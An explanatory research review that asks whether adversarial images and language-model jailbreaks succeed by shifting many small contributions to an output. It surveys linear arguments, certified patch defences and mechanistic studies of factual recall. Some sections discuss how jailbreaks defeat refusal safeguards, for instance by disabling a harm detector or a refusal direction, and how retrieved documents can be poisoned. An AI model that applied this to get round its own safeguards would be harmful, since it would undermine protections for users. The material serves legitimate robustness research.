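# Do adversarial inputs work by tipping a sum of many small contributions?

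## What does it mean to say that small contributions add up to an adversarial failure?

An adversarial input is one designed to make a machine-learning model fail. It may be a photograph with slightly altered pixels that an image classifier mislabels, or a message worded so that a chatbot gives help it would normally refuse. One of several explanations for why such inputs work starts from the fact that a neural network's output is often a sum. If the sum has many small contributions, an attacker who nudges most of them in the same direction can change the total without changing any one of them by much. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) gave this explanation for images in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, writing that "many infinitesimal changes" to the input can add up to "one large change to the output". The general form of this explanation is the additive account, the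 hypothesis that adversarial inputs succeed by shifting many small, independently triggered contributions to an output in the same direction.

### Altered images and rewritten prompts

The term "adversarial example" comes from *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013), which reported that a non-random change too faint to see could alter a network's prediction for an image. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) illustrates this with two pictures of a panda that people can't tell apart. The network labels the original photograph correctly but gives a different answer for the other. These attacks work within a perturbation budget, a limit on how far the attacker may change the input. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, give the example of 8/255 per pixel, or eight steps on a brightness scale from 0 to 255.

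*Defense Against the Dark Arts* (2018) notes that the field has no standard definition of "adversarial example" and prefers a broad one: any input that an attacker has intentionally designed to cause a mistake, however large the change. The glossary of NIST (2025), the US standards institute, requires the input to be modified but sets no limit on the modification. Under these broad definitions, a jailbreak is also an adversarial example. The narrow definition, in which a person still reads the altered image correctly, is more useful for comparing adversarial examples with jailbreaks.

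A jailbreak is a prompt built to make a language model answer a request that it was trained to refuse. In *Jailbroken*, Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023) describe an attacker who modifies a prompt for some restricted behaviour to try to get an on-topic response to the original prompt. They point out that the attacker wants something the model is able to do, whereas an adversarial image causes an error. *SoK* (2026), a survey of jailbreak research, scores success by comparing the response with the original request, because the modified prompt may no longer resemble that request.

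The request, then, stays fixed. In *Mission Impossible*, Su, Kempe and Ullrich (2024) define this precisely by splitting a prompt into a concept, such as "a tutorial on making a cake", and a query, the instruction wrapped around it. The attacker may change the query but not the concept. That is a much looser limit than eight brightness steps. Rando and colleagues explain why nobody has found a tighter one. Replacing a cat with a dog and getting the label "dog" is not an interesting attack, so image researchers need a budget small enough that the cat remains a cat. Harmful text is unwelcome whatever prompt produced it, so the attacker's goal sets no natural bound on the prompt.

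With images, the tight budget partly supports the additive account. No pixel can change much, so a large change in the output has to come from many pixels together, or from a network that is extremely sensitive to a few. Jailbreaks have no comparable limit. An attacker who may rewrite the whole prompt can make a few large changes as easily as many small ones, so whether successful jailbreaks rely on small shifts has to be measured.

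### Writing the output as a sum

A classifier gives each possible class a raw score, or logit, and then converts the scores into probabilities. A language model does the same for each possible next token (a word or piece of a word). *Estimating Neural Network Robustness via Lipschitz Constant and Architecture Sensitivity* (2024) defines the margin as the gap between the largest and second-largest logits, which is the winner's lead over its closest rival. *Mechanistic Interpretability in the Presence of Architectural Obfuscation* (2025) shows that the difference between two logits equals the difference between their log probabilities, because the conversion subtracts the same term from every logit. A margin of 2 therefore means the winner is about 7.4 times as probable as the rival, and a margin of 0 means a tie.

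Between input and output, a network computes long lists of numbers, its activations. A feature is a property of the input that the model represents, usually as a direction in those activations. (In work on non-robust features the word covers any function of the input that correlates with the label.) Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, write the activations $h$ as an approximate sum of feature directions $v_j$, each multiplied by the strength $a_j$ with which its feature is present. In the final layer, the logit for class $c$ is the dot product of $h$ with a vector $w_c$ that belongs to the class. Putting the two together gives

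$$z_c \approx \sum_j a_j \,(w_c \cdot v_j).$$

Each term in the sum is the strength of a feature times the weight of that feature's direction in the class score. Networks may represent more features than they have dimensions, which researchers call superposition. When they do, the features' directions overlap.

Transformers, the networks behind current language models, let researchers divide the total a second way, by component. At each position in the text, a transformer keeps a running vector called the residual stream. Attention heads copy information into it from other positions, and MLP layers process each position separately. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, showed that the heads in a layer work in parallel and that each adds its own output to the stream. At any point, the stream equals the token's starting vector plus everything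 earlier layers have added. *Every Component Is a Lookup* (2026) writes the same sum with one term for each head, each MLP layer and the starting vector. The step from the stream to the logits is linear apart from a rescaling, so researchers can directly compute how much each component adds to a given logit. Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda (2024), in *Summing Up the Facts*, describe this technique, direct logit attribution, and extend it to split one head's contribution among the pieces of text the head reads from.

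### The flip condition

Let $m(x)$ be the margin of the winning output over one rival on input $x$, and let $c_i(x)$ be the amount that part $i$ adds to that margin. Some of these amounts are negative. Then

$$m(x) = \sum_i c_i(x).$$

The attacker replaces $x$ with $x'$. The rival overtakes the winner when

$$\sum_i \big[c_i(x) - c_i(x')\big] > m(x).$$

To flip the output, the attacker's changes to the contributions must lower their total by more than the margin. Suppose the margin is 3 and 600 parts contribute to it. Lowering each contribution by 0.01 takes 6 off the margin and flips the output. Lowering half of them by 0.01 and raising the other half by the same amount leaves the margin unchanged. Removing a single part that contributes 3.5 also flips the output. Every flip meets this condition, whatever its cause, so meeting it is no evidence for the additive account. The evidence has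 to come from how the total change is divided among the parts.

An attacker's leverage is the largest change in the margin that the attacker can cause within the changes allowed. An input is safe if the leverage is smaller than the margin. Work on certified robustness turns this into guarantees by bounding the leverage from above. It uses the Lipschitz constant $L$, a number such that the output never moves more than $L$ times as far as the input. If a perturbation has length at most $\epsilon$, then *Estimating Neural Network Robustness via Lipschitz Constant and Architecture Sensitivity* gives the guarantee that the prediction cannot change so long as

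$$\sqrt{2}\,L\,\epsilon < m(x).$$

The factor of $\sqrt{2}$ allows for one logit falling while the other rises. *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026) reviews guarantees of this type for other measures of length. The bound can be very loose. *Formal Guarantees on the Robustness of a Classifier against Adversarial Manipulation* (2017) observes that a good classifier is nearly flat over large regions with sharp transitions between classes, so a single constant for the whole network is set by the sharpest transition. The paper instead bounds how fast the difference between two scores can change near the input. Even so, an input that fails the test may be safe, and the bound does not distinguish a network with one very sensitive part from a network with thousands of slightly sensitive ones.

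A jailbreak's output is a whole text, so the margin needs a proxy. A natural choice is the logit of a token that opens a refusal minus the logit of a token that opens an answer, both measured at the first token of the reply. Rando and colleagues describe a similar proxy, the probability of an agreeable opening phrase, and criticize how the field measures success. A reply can start agreeably and contain nothing harmful, yet many automated graders count any reply that isn't a refusal as a successful attack. Wei and colleagues use a third label, "unclear", for replies that neither refuse nor address the request. A flip at the first token is therefore a useful measurement, but it doesn't always mean that the jailbreak succeeded.

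### Four claims that can fail separately

The additive account bundles together four claims:

1. The contributions add. Shifting two of them together changes the margin by the sum of what each shift does alone.
2. There are many contributions, and each is small compared with the margin.
3. Each contribution responds to its own trigger in the input, whether or not the others respond.
4. An attacker can shift many of them at once in the same direction.

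The architecture of a transformer does not by itself prove that contributions add. *How the Residual Stream is (Not) Linear* explains that the stream is a sum on any one input, but a change at an early layer gives every later layer a different input, so those layers may add something different, in ways that simple addition does not predict. It also notes that even a network without residual connections can trivially be written as a sum. Additivity therefore has to be tested by making changes. It would be evidence for additivity if the combined effect of two edits came close to the sum of their separate effects. Evidence against it would be a pair of edits that do nothing alone but flip the output together, or a second edit that stops mattering once the first is in place.

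The number of contributions depends on how finely a researcher divides the model, so the unit has to be fixed before counting. A head's output is a sum over positions in the text, for example, and dividing it by position can turn one large contribution into fifty small ones. The claim that small contributions add up to a failure gains support if many components are needed to explain the fall in the margin, and loses support if restoring one or two components to their values before the attack brings back the original output. Removing a single component and seeing no effect is weaker evidence, because another component may compensate for the loss. Chughtai and colleagues call a model's output additive when several components independently push towards the right answer, differ in what else they push towards, and together favour that answer even where some of them alone would not. "Several" might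 mean only four, so a model can be additive in their sense without having many small contributions.

Separate triggering is probably the easiest of the four claims to get wrong. Suppose a model has an early component that detects harmful requests, and 200 later components that each add a little towards refusal when they receive its signal. An attack that disables the detector makes all 200 contributions fall together. Measurements at the output would show many small shifts in one direction, exactly as the additive account predicts, even though the attack disabled only one component. To tell the cases apart, a researcher has to intervene, either by holding the early component fixed to see whether the later contributions still fall, or by changing one piece of the input at a time to see whether each piece has its own effect. The same doubt applies to the refusal direction, a direction in a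 language model's activations whose removal stops refusals.

An attacker has to change the input so that many contributions shift in the same direction. An arbitrary change raises some contributions and lowers others, and Goodfellow and colleagues note that zero-mean random noise has, on average, no effect on a fixed weighted sum. The input also has to allow a coordinated change. This is easier with pixels, which can be changed almost independently, than with words, because replacing one word may shift hundreds of contributions, some of them in the wrong direction. The claim that small contributions add up would gain support if successful attacks lowered most of the contributions they affected, and if attackers could shift the sum further when more contributions were available. Large rises and falls that nearly cancel, leaving a small remainder to decide the outcome, would count against it.

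### Rival explanations

Three other kinds of failure could produce the same wrong output:

- One strong component is disabled, and the output depended on it.
- The input never triggers the safeguard, because it lies outside what safety training covered.
- The model has learned a faulty rule, and gives the wrong output whenever the rule applies.

If an attack works by disabling one component, restoring that component alone should bring back the original output. A safeguard that was never triggered is harder to distinguish from the additive account. Wei and colleagues call this mismatched generalization, and *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) describes it as safeguards that fail to cover specific unsafe queries. In both cases, the contributions towards refusal are smaller than for the plain request. But if the safeguard was never triggered,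 they should be close to absent from the start of the reply, whereas on the additive account the safeguard can respond and still be outweighed. A faulty rule should cause errors on inputs that nobody has tampered with, and those errors should persist when the input changes slightly.

Wei and colleagues also propose a failure that fits a sum, which they call competing objectives. Training to follow instructions pulls against training to be safe, and one could picture the two as groups of contributions with opposite signs. Their account places the conflict in the training objectives, however, and it could involve thousands of components or only three. According to Stevinson and colleagues, the field attributes adversarial vulnerability to several causes at once, so the additive account could explain altered images but not most jailbreaks.

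## Why can a sum of weak signals be accurate on ordinary inputs and easy to overturn on chosen ones?

Goodfellow and colleagues argued that even a plain weighted sum is vulnerable to adversarial examples if it has enough inputs, and that deep networks are vulnerable because they behave too much like such a sum. Some researchers had initially suspected that the cause was the networks' extreme nonlinearity.

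### The linear argument

A linear classifier multiplies each input $x_i$ by a fixed weight $w_i$, adds up the results and picks a class by the sign of the total. Suppose it has $n$ inputs, and an attacker may change each of them by at most $\epsilon$. To lower the score as far as possible, the attacker moves every input by the full $\epsilon$, down where the weight is positive and up where it is negative. If $m$ is the average size of a weight, the score falls by

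$$\epsilon \sum_{i=1}^{n} |w_i| = \epsilon\, m\, n.$$

The limit on each input stays the same however many inputs there are, but the total shift grows in proportion to their number.

Random changes of the same size mostly cancel. If a coin toss decides the direction of each change, the average shift is zero and the variances of the terms add, so the typical shift is $\epsilon \sqrt{\sum_i w_i^2}$, or $\epsilon\, m \sqrt{n}$ when every weight has size $m$. In that case, the coordinated change is $\sqrt{n}$ times as effective as the typical random one. A colour photograph 224 pixels on a side has 150,528 inputs, so the factor for a sum over all of them is about 388. A classifier can therefore tolerate visible camera noise and still fail on a much fainter coordinated pattern.

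Goodfellow and colleagues tested this on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digit images, with a linear classifier that told 3s from 7s. Its error rate was 1.6% on ordinary digits and 99% after they moved each pixel by 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1. Changes that large are plainly visible, though people can still read the digits, so the result is better evidence that many changes add up than that the changes can be "infinitesimal". They also tested whether training with random noise would protect a nonlinear network. A network trained on digits with random changes of 0.25 per pixel misclassified 86.2% of attacked digits, compared with 89.4% for a network trained without the noise.

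### One strong signal and ten thousand weak ones

The linear argument gives the size of the shift but not the margin it has to overcome. *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) describes an artificial classification task in which both the shift and the margin are easy to calculate. The label $y$ is $+1$ or $-1$ with equal probability. One strong feature equals the label with probability $p$, say 0.95, and equals its opposite otherwise. Each of $d$ weak features is drawn from a normal distribution with mean $\eta y$ and variance 1, where $\eta$ is small, so each is only weakly correlated with the label.

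With $d = 10{,}000$ weak features and $\eta = 0.03$, a classifier that uses only one of them is right about 51.2% of the time. A classifier that adds up all 10,000 has a signal of $10{,}000 \times 0.03 = 300$ in favour of the correct label. The noise grows only with the square root of the number of features, so its standard deviation is 100. The total has the wrong sign only when the noise opposes the signal by more than three standard deviations, which happens about once in 740 cases. The sum is therefore right 99.9% of the time, compared with 95% for the strong feature.

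If an attacker shifts every weak feature by 0.06 against the label, each shift is 6% of that feature's standard deviation, too small to detect by looking at one feature. But together the shifts take $10{,}000 \times 0.06 = 600$ off the total, so the signal goes from 300 to −300 and accuracy falls to 0.1%. If each 0.06 shift is in a random direction instead, the signal stays at 300 on average and the standard deviation of the noise rises only from 100 to about 100.2, so accuracy hardly changes.

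The general formula for the summing classifier shows where the weakness comes from. If the attacker shifts each feature by $\epsilon$, accuracy is

$$\Phi\big((\eta - \epsilon)\sqrt{d}\,\big),$$

where $\Phi(z)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below $z$. With no attack, accuracy depends on $\eta\sqrt{d}$, so a large number of features can make up for a weak signal in each. To reduce the classifier to a coin toss, however, the attacker needs only $\epsilon = \eta$, however many features there are. With a million features and $\eta = 0.003$, the classifier is as accurate as before, and a shift of 0.006 per feature does the damage that previously took 0.06.

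Tsipras and colleagues proved that no way of combining the features avoids this. Any classifier for this task that is right at least $1-\delta$ of the time on ordinary inputs is right at most $\frac{p}{1-p}\,\delta$ of the time against an attacker who can shift every feature by $2\eta$. With $p = 0.95$, a classifier with 99% accuracy on ordinary inputs is right at most 19% of the time under attack. To exceed 95% accuracy on ordinary inputs, a classifier has to use the weak features, and the attacker can reverse all of them. The theorem covers every classifier, whether or not it sums the features, so the trade-off in this task comes from the data.

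A classifier can resist this attack by ignoring the weak features. Tsipras and colleagues showed that, for slightly stronger weak signals ($\eta$ of at least 0.04 when $d$ is 10,000), standard training of a common type of linear classifier gives more than 99% accuracy on ordinary inputs and less than 1% under attack. Adversarial training, in which the model learns from attacked inputs, produces a classifier with 95% accuracy in both conditions. They saw a similar pattern in linear classifiers for MNIST, where the standard classifier gave weight even to pixels faintly correlated with the label, which the robust one ignored. Handwritten digits are a very simple case, and the experiments on non-robust features address whether photographs contain thousands of weak but real signals.

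### Do more inputs always make a classifier weaker?

Tanay and Griffin (2016), in *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, raised a strong objection to the linear argument. If pixels and weights keep the same typical values, the attacker's shift and the score itself both grow in proportion to the number of inputs, so their ratio stays constant. They enlarged MNIST digits from 28 to 200 pixels on a side by interpolation, added a little noise, and trained a linear classifier at each size. Making the classifier misclassify 99% of the digits took an average change of about 0.16 per pixel at both sizes, although the large images had about 50 times as many pixels.

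They also built a linear classification problem with no adversarial examples. The left half of each image is random noise, and the right half is entirely black in one class and entirely white in the other. The classifier learns to ignore the left half and add up the right. Although it sums 5,000 pixels, an attacker has to turn the right half grey to reach the boundary between the classes, and a person would then also hesitate over the label.

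The model of Tsipras and colleagues accounts for both results. Tanay and Griffin's ratio stays constant when each new pixel is as informative as the old ones, and in the black-and-white problem each pixel carries a signal as large as its whole range. Adding inputs makes a classifier more vulnerable only if its accuracy then comes from individually weaker signals. So the original linear argument left out a premise it needs, that the average signal per input is small compared with the change the attacker may make.

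Interpolation is a poor test of that premise because it adds pixels but hardly any new detail. Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*, instead shrank high-resolution images step by step, so the larger versions contained real detail that the smaller ones lacked. Across a range of architectures, adversarial examples became easier to construct as resolution rose. This is consistent with a classifier using additional weak signals in the fine detail, but they did not test that explanation, and they leave open whether the cause lies in the data and its geometry or in the architecture of the networks.

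Tanay and Griffin's own explanation is that a boundary between classes can tilt until it lies very close to the data. The boundary tilts along directions in which the data barely vary, so accuracy on ordinary images doesn't fall. One such direction can be enough, so a weighted sum may be fragile without many small contributions. The dispute is still open. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (2026) discusses both theories and proposes another, that the set of images a network assigns to a single concept has far too many dimensions.

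### How many contributions, and how far each can move

In the 10,000-feature example the attacker could reach every feature but could move each by only 0.06. Changing those two limits changes the outcome completely, even though the classifier is the same sum throughout:

| Features the attacker shifts | Shift of each | Average total | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.06 | −300 | 0.1% |
| 10,000 | 0.03 | 0 | 50% |
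| 1,000 | 0.06 | 240 | 99.2% |
| 1,000 | 0.6 | −300 | 0.1% |
| 1 | 600 | −300 | 0.1% |

The attacker's influence on the sum is the number of features within reach multiplied by the largest possible shift in each. A defender can keep using a sum safely by limiting either factor enough. Work on adversarial patches applies this idea. A patch attack, such as a sticker on a road sign, can change the pixels in one small area by any amount but leaves the rest of the image alone.

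Brendel and Bethge (2019), in *Approximating CNNs with Bag-of-local-Features models works surprisingly well on ImageNet*, built networks called BagNets that add up local evidence by design. A BagNet separately calculates how strongly each small square of the image supports each class, then averages the results. It ignores where the squares are, so a picture of five unconnected wheels would carry more evidence for "bike" than a photograph of a bicycle. On ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, the correct label was among the network's top five guesses 87.6% of the time with squares of 33 by 33 pixels, and 80.5% of the time with 17 by 17.

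An ordinary network also averages local evidence in its last step, but each piece of that evidence depends on a much larger area. In *PatchGuard*, Xiang, Bhagoji and colleagues (2020) attacked ResNet-50, a widely used image network in which each local feature can respond to a region 483 pixels wide, wider than the whole picture. With patches covering 3% of the pixels, they made it misclassify 99.9% of ImageNet photographs. They identified two causes, which match the two limits in the table. The patch lay within the region that most local features respond to, and it produced extremely large values in favour of the wrong class, which a plain average does not limit.

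BagNets deal with the first cause, since a small patch touches only a few squares. They do nothing about the second. The simplest remedy is to cap the evidence. Suppose each square can give a class between 0 and $B$ points, and a patch can touch at most $k$ squares. The attacker can take at most $kB$ from the correct class and give at most $kB$ to a rival, so the prediction cannot change if

$$m(x) > 2kB.$$

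This guarantee covers every possible patch of that size. A cap also need not reduce accuracy much. When Brendel and Bethge replaced each square's evidence with a yes or no, top-five accuracy fell by only three or four points at the best threshold.

PatchGuard, Xiang and colleagues' defence, replaces the fixed cap with a mask. For each class, it finds the window of the image with the most evidence for that class and deletes it before adding up the rest. The window is large enough to cover everything a patch can influence. Suppose the squares outside the patch give a wrong class $t$ points, and the attacker adds $e$ more inside the patch. The deleted window holds at least $e$ points, because it is at least as strong as the window covering the patch, so at most $t$ points remain however large $e$ is. The correct class can also lose evidence, because the attacker can erase what is inside the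 patch and the defence then deletes the strongest remaining window. PatchGuard certifies an image if the correct class would still win wherever the patch is placed.

Later defences apply the mask to the image itself. PatchCleanser covers parts of the image in two rounds and compares the predictions. *CertMask* (Lyu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) needs only one round, using masks arranged so that several of them completely cover any possible patch. The paper compares the methods on ImageNet by certified accuracy, which is the share of images that a method classifies correctly with a proof that no patch of 2% of the pixels can change the answer.

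| Defence | Accuracy without attack | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| BagNet with capped evidence | 49.5% | 7.1% |
| PatchGuard, on a BagNet | 54.6% | 26.0% |
| PatchCleanser, on a vision transformer | 83.9% | 62.1% |
| CertMask, on a vision transformer | 84.5% | 75.5% |

Part of the jump between the second and third rows comes from using a stronger network. Masking the image lets a defender use any network, including one whose internal workings are not additive, because the guarantee comes from removing the patch.

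Such a guarantee requires the network to recognize an image with a piece missing. *Certified Defense against Adversarial Patches on Traffic Signs via Mask-Aware Training* (2026) found that PatchCleanser, applied to two ordinary traffic-sign networks, certified only 1.7% and 4.8% of images, because the networks misclassified the masked signs. After training with masks, the same defence certified 53.5% and 60.0%. Spreading the evidence across many features helps a classifier tolerate missing pieces. In the 10,000-feature example, deleting a tenth of the features would lower accuracy by only about a tenth of a percentage point. Relying on many small contributions therefore protects a classifier from an attacker who can change only a few of them, but leaves it exposed to one who can change them all.

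Researchers are still developing robust aggregation, as this family of methods is called, for images, and they now apply it to text as well. *MRCert* (2026) extends certified recovery to images that already carry a patch when they reach the classifier. *PRA-RAG* (2026) applies robust aggregation to language models that answer from retrieved documents, some of which an attacker may have planted. It samples small groups of the retrieved texts and combines their representations, and its standard test poisons up to a fifth of the texts. Documents, like patches, are units that a defender can count and leave out, but an ordinary prompt has no such units because the attacker may write all of it.

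### Why averaging many predictors does not help much

One could also combine whole predictors, in the hope that an attack on one will not fool the others. Goodfellow and colleagues averaged twelve networks trained separately on MNIST. The ensemble misclassified 91.1% of digits when the attack was designed against all twelve networks, and 87.9% when it was designed against just one. Averaging gave almost no protection because the same pixel changes moved nearly all the networks the same way.

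Fort and Lakshminarayanan (2024), in *Ensemble everything everywhere*, tried to make the predictors disagree under attack. They gave a network several noisy copies of each image at different resolutions and took a separate prediction from many of its layers. They observed that when an attack changed the final answer from dog to car, the intermediate layers often still predicted dog. In a plain average, one layer with an extreme score can outweigh the rest. Their aggregation rule, CrossMax, first rescales the scores so that no single layer or class can dominate, then takes the median or another high-ranking score for each class instead of the mean.

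Without adversarial training, the defence had a reported accuracy of about 72% on CIFAR-10 and 48% on CIFAR-100, two collections of small photographs in 10 and 100 classes, under a standard suite of attacks that could change each pixel by at most 8/255. Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, retrained the defence from its released code. Accuracy was 62% and 48% under the standard suite, but attacks designed for this defence lowered it to 11% and 14%. The earlier figures were too high because of gradient masking. The defence's randomness and the CrossMax rule hid the direction in which an attacker should change the image, without removing the adversarial examples. Images that Zhang and colleagues altered to fool a version with a plain average often fooled the full defence as well.

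The first version of this evaluation had an error. Fort (2025), in *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles*, showed that its attack code let changes add up to as much as 160/255, twenty times the limit. The 11% and 14% figures come from the corrected version. With a larger model and properly limited attacks, Fort measured a preliminary accuracy of more than 20% on CIFAR-100. Fort also reported that some of the successful attacks changed what people saw. For example, an audience that had to choose from a short list of classes called an altered house a road. The two evaluations used different models, so their numbers can both be right. By either measurement, the defence has some robustness, but much less than the original 48%.

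CrossMax limits the influence of any one extreme layer, but every layer draws on the same pixels, and the attacker may change all of them. Nothing in the design limits how many layers a single perturbation can affect, so CrossMax, unlike patch defences, has no $k$ from which to calculate a guarantee.

### Deep networks are not linear

This arithmetic assumes that each pixel has a fixed weight, but in a deep network the effect of a pixel depends on the other pixels. The usual reply is that the attacker makes only small changes, and a deep network is almost linear over a small enough range. Many networks consist of weighted sums and simple units that pass positive values on unchanged and replace negative values with zero. As long as no unit switches between these two states, such a network is exactly linear in its input. A perturbation does switch some units, so measurements are needed to tell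 whether the linear approximation holds up to the largest perturbation allowed.

When Goodfellow and colleagues moved one digit steadily in an attack direction, the logits changed along nearly straight lines with a few bends. They also found that a single step, calculated as if the network were linear, was enough to make a nonlinear network misclassify 89.4% of MNIST digits.

A more demanding test came from Godfrey, Kvinge and colleagues (2023), in *How many dimensions are required to find an adversarial example?* They allowed the attacker to change only a random subset of the pixels, and varied both the size of the subset and the limit on each pixel. In a linear classifier, success should depend only on the product

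$$\epsilon \times \frac{\text{number of pixels within reach}}{\text{total number of pixels}},$$

so that an attacker with half the pixels needs twice the change in each, as in the table of shifted features. Networks trained on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet followed this rule closely. If the budget limits the overall length of the perturbation instead of the change per pixel, the linear model predicts the square root of the share, and the networks followed that too. The fit was worse when the budget limited the sum of all the changes, a case in which the linear model itself makes the attacker's best move depend on the few most sensitive inputs. Some nonlinear theories lead to the same square-root rule, so the experiment does not single out linearity as the cause. It does show that, for pixels, leverage really is roughly a matter of how many times how much.

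The linear argument requires a deep network to be nearly linear only in the neighbourhood of each image, and the weights may differ from one image to the next. It doesn't require the network to resemble a single linear classifier. Tanay and Griffin found that attacks on linear MNIST classifiers are visible and smooth, and resemble the difference between an average 3 and an average 7, whereas attacks on deep networks for photographs look like faint static. A linear classifier trained on pixels is therefore a poor stand-in for a deep network. A deep network can also learn to respond less to small changes near its training images, which a linear one cannot do while still separating the classes. Adversarial training cut the error rate of Goodfellow and colleagues' network under the single-step attack from 89.4% to 17.9%.

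The approximation gets worse for larger changes, by an amount that depends on the network. Brendel and Bethge blanked out squares of an image, one at a time and then all together, and compared the joint effect on the class score with the sum of the individual effects. In VGG-16, an older network, the joint effect was close to the sum when the squares were more than about 30 pixels apart. Deeper and more accurate networks showed stronger interactions between distant parts of the image.

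## Do trained networks really decide by adding up many small contributions?

A transformer's logits are a sum by design, so a researcher can always list what each component contributed. Only experiments can show how many contributions matter, how large they are, and whether changing one changes another.

### Direct logit attribution, step by step

The usual way to draw up the list is direct logit attribution. For a prompt such as "The Colosseum is in the country of", it works as follows:

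1. Run the model and record the vector $C_i$ that each component adds to the residual stream at the last word of the prompt. Together with that word's starting vector, these add up to the final stream $r$.
2. Record the number $\sigma$ by which the model divides $r$. This step, called normalisation, keeps the stream at a standard size, so $\sigma$ is larger when $r$ is longer.
3. Look up the vector $w$ that the model uses to score each possible next token. The logit of "Italy" is the dot product of $w_{\text{Italy}}$ with $r/\sigma$.
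4. Split that product by component. Component $i$ contributes the following amount to Italy's lead over, say, Albania:

$$c_i = \frac{(w_{\text{Italy}} - w_{\text{Albania}}) \cdot C_i}{\sigma}.$$

These amounts, plus any fixed bias, add up to the margin. When researchers have no particular rival token in mind, they compare a token's logit with the average over the whole vocabulary. They can also divide a head's contribution into the parts that came from "Colosseum" and from "country of".

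The method has two limits. First, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) point out in *The Hydra Effect* that the logits are linear in the components' outputs only while $\sigma$ keeps the value it had in that run. Second, the method measures only a component's direct effect, which is what its output adds to the logit. An early component may have no direct effect and still be indispensable, because later components depend on its output.

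### Recalling that the Colosseum is in Italy

Chughtai and colleagues applied this method to factual recall in Pythia-2.8B, an open model with 2.8 billion parameters. They wrote 106 prompts, each with a subject ("the Colosseum") and a relation ("is in the country of"), and sorted the attention heads by where their support for the right answer came from. Subject heads drew more than ten times as much support from the subject's words as from the relation's, relation heads did the reverse, and mixed heads fell in between. The MLP layers at the last word made up the fourth mechanism.

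Subject heads retrieve facts about the subject whether or not those facts answer the question. One of them promotes "basketball" even when the question is which country Michael Jordan is from. Relation heads promote many countries, or many sports, mostly regardless of the subject. To test this, Chughtai and colleagues swapped the outputs of the top five relation heads between prompts with the same relation but different subjects. The swap did not change performance on average for sports, and it slightly changed one of their two measures for countries. The MLP layers also promoted countries in general. For the Eiffel Tower, the tokens they promoted most were the beginnings of names such as Niger and Burkina Faso, not France.

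Two of the mixed heads show why one contribution may not be enough. For the Colosseum prompt, they added these amounts to the logits of two candidate answers:

| Head | Italy | Rome |
|---|---|---|
| Layer 23, head 22 | 1.257 | 0.938 |
| Layer 26, head 8 | 1.072 | 1.206 |
| Sum | 2.329 | 2.144 |

On its own, the second head would favour "Rome", which is associated with the Colosseum but is not a country. Added together, the two heads favour "Italy" by 0.185, and components that promote countries in general can widen that lead. In the full model, "Italy" came first, "Albania" second and "Rome" third. The runners-up fit the explanation well, since "Albania" matches only the relation (being a country) and "Rome" matches only the subject (the Colosseum).

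Chughtai and colleagues found that, over the whole dataset, subject heads supplied 18% of the right answer's logit, relation heads 24%, mixed heads 27% and MLP layers 30%, excluding several components that pushed against the answer. They also cut each group's direct path to the output. On the country prompts, this raised the model's prediction error by 250% for the subject heads, 710% for the relation heads, 375% for the mixed heads and 207% for the MLP layers. The groups' importance varied a lot with the question, and on the sports prompts, cutting the subject heads' path raised the error by only 17%.

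These are large contributions from a few groups, and the definition of additivity that Chughtai and colleagues use doesn't require contributions to be many or small. Their toy example is a model that tests whether a number is divisible by 6. One circuit adds 1 to the score if the number is even, another adds 1 if it is divisible by 3, and a fixed bias subtracts 1.5. Multiples of 6 score 0.5 and all other numbers score below zero. The model adds two independent pieces of evidence, but each is twice the size of the margin, so losing either one flips the answer. The factual-recall result is therefore better evidence that contributions combine by addition than that they are many and small.

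### When a few heads decide

Google DeepMind studied how the same model handles a narrower question, whether each of 1,500 athletes plays baseball, basketball or American football. Only a small set of components had any meaningful direct effect on the answer. Of the six strongest heads, five got much of their information from the output of the sixth, head 20 in layer 16. The researchers then replaced everything from layer 16 onwards with a simple linear classifier built from that one head's weights, and accuracy fell only from 100% to 98%. Here, many effects at the output share one source, which a list of direct effects would not reveal.

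The two studies of Pythia-2.8B are compatible because they measure different margins. A component that adds 2 to the logit of every sport doesn't change basketball's lead over baseball, but it adds 2 to basketball's lead over a word like "his". Comparing only sports cancels the contributions that favor sports in general. So the number of contributions that matter depends on which word the attacker wants the model to output instead.

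*Competition of Mechanisms* (Ortu, Jin and colleagues, 2024) tests whether a language model copies a word from its prompt or recalls a fact when the two conflict. Each prompt states a falsehood, such as "The iPhone was developed by Google", and then repeats the sentence without its last word. The model can complete it by copying "Google" or recalling "Apple". GPT-2 small, a 2019 model with 144 attention heads, gave the copied word a higher probability than the correct one in 96% of 10,000 prompts.

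Two heads supplied about 70% of the total push against copying. Both mainly attended to the false word and lowered its logit, whereas Ortu and colleagues had expected such heads to promote the true answer. Removing both heads cut the share of factual answers from 4.1% to 0.7%. Multiplying each head's attention to the false word by five, which changed two of 33,264 attention values, raised the share from 4% to 50%. In the larger Pythia-6.9B, changing three values raised it from 30% to 50%.

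The additive account describes many small contributions, but the researchers made a large change to just two. However, they made that change inside the model, and someone who controls only the prompt may be unable to strengthen those two heads without disturbing others. The experiment shows that a few components can determine the output when the alternatives are closely matched, but it doesn't show that adversarial inputs work by changing those components.

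### Correct answers that don't come from memory

Studies of factual recall usually keep the prompts that a model completes correctly and average the results. Saynova, Hagström and colleagues (2024), in *Fact Recall, Heuristics or Pure Guesswork?*, showed that this mixes different processes. A model may complete "Astrid Lindgren was born in" with "Sweden" because it has memorised the fact, or because the name sounds Swedish. In a standard set of 1,209 facts, they judged that the model's answers for 510 probably rested on heuristics like the sound of a name.

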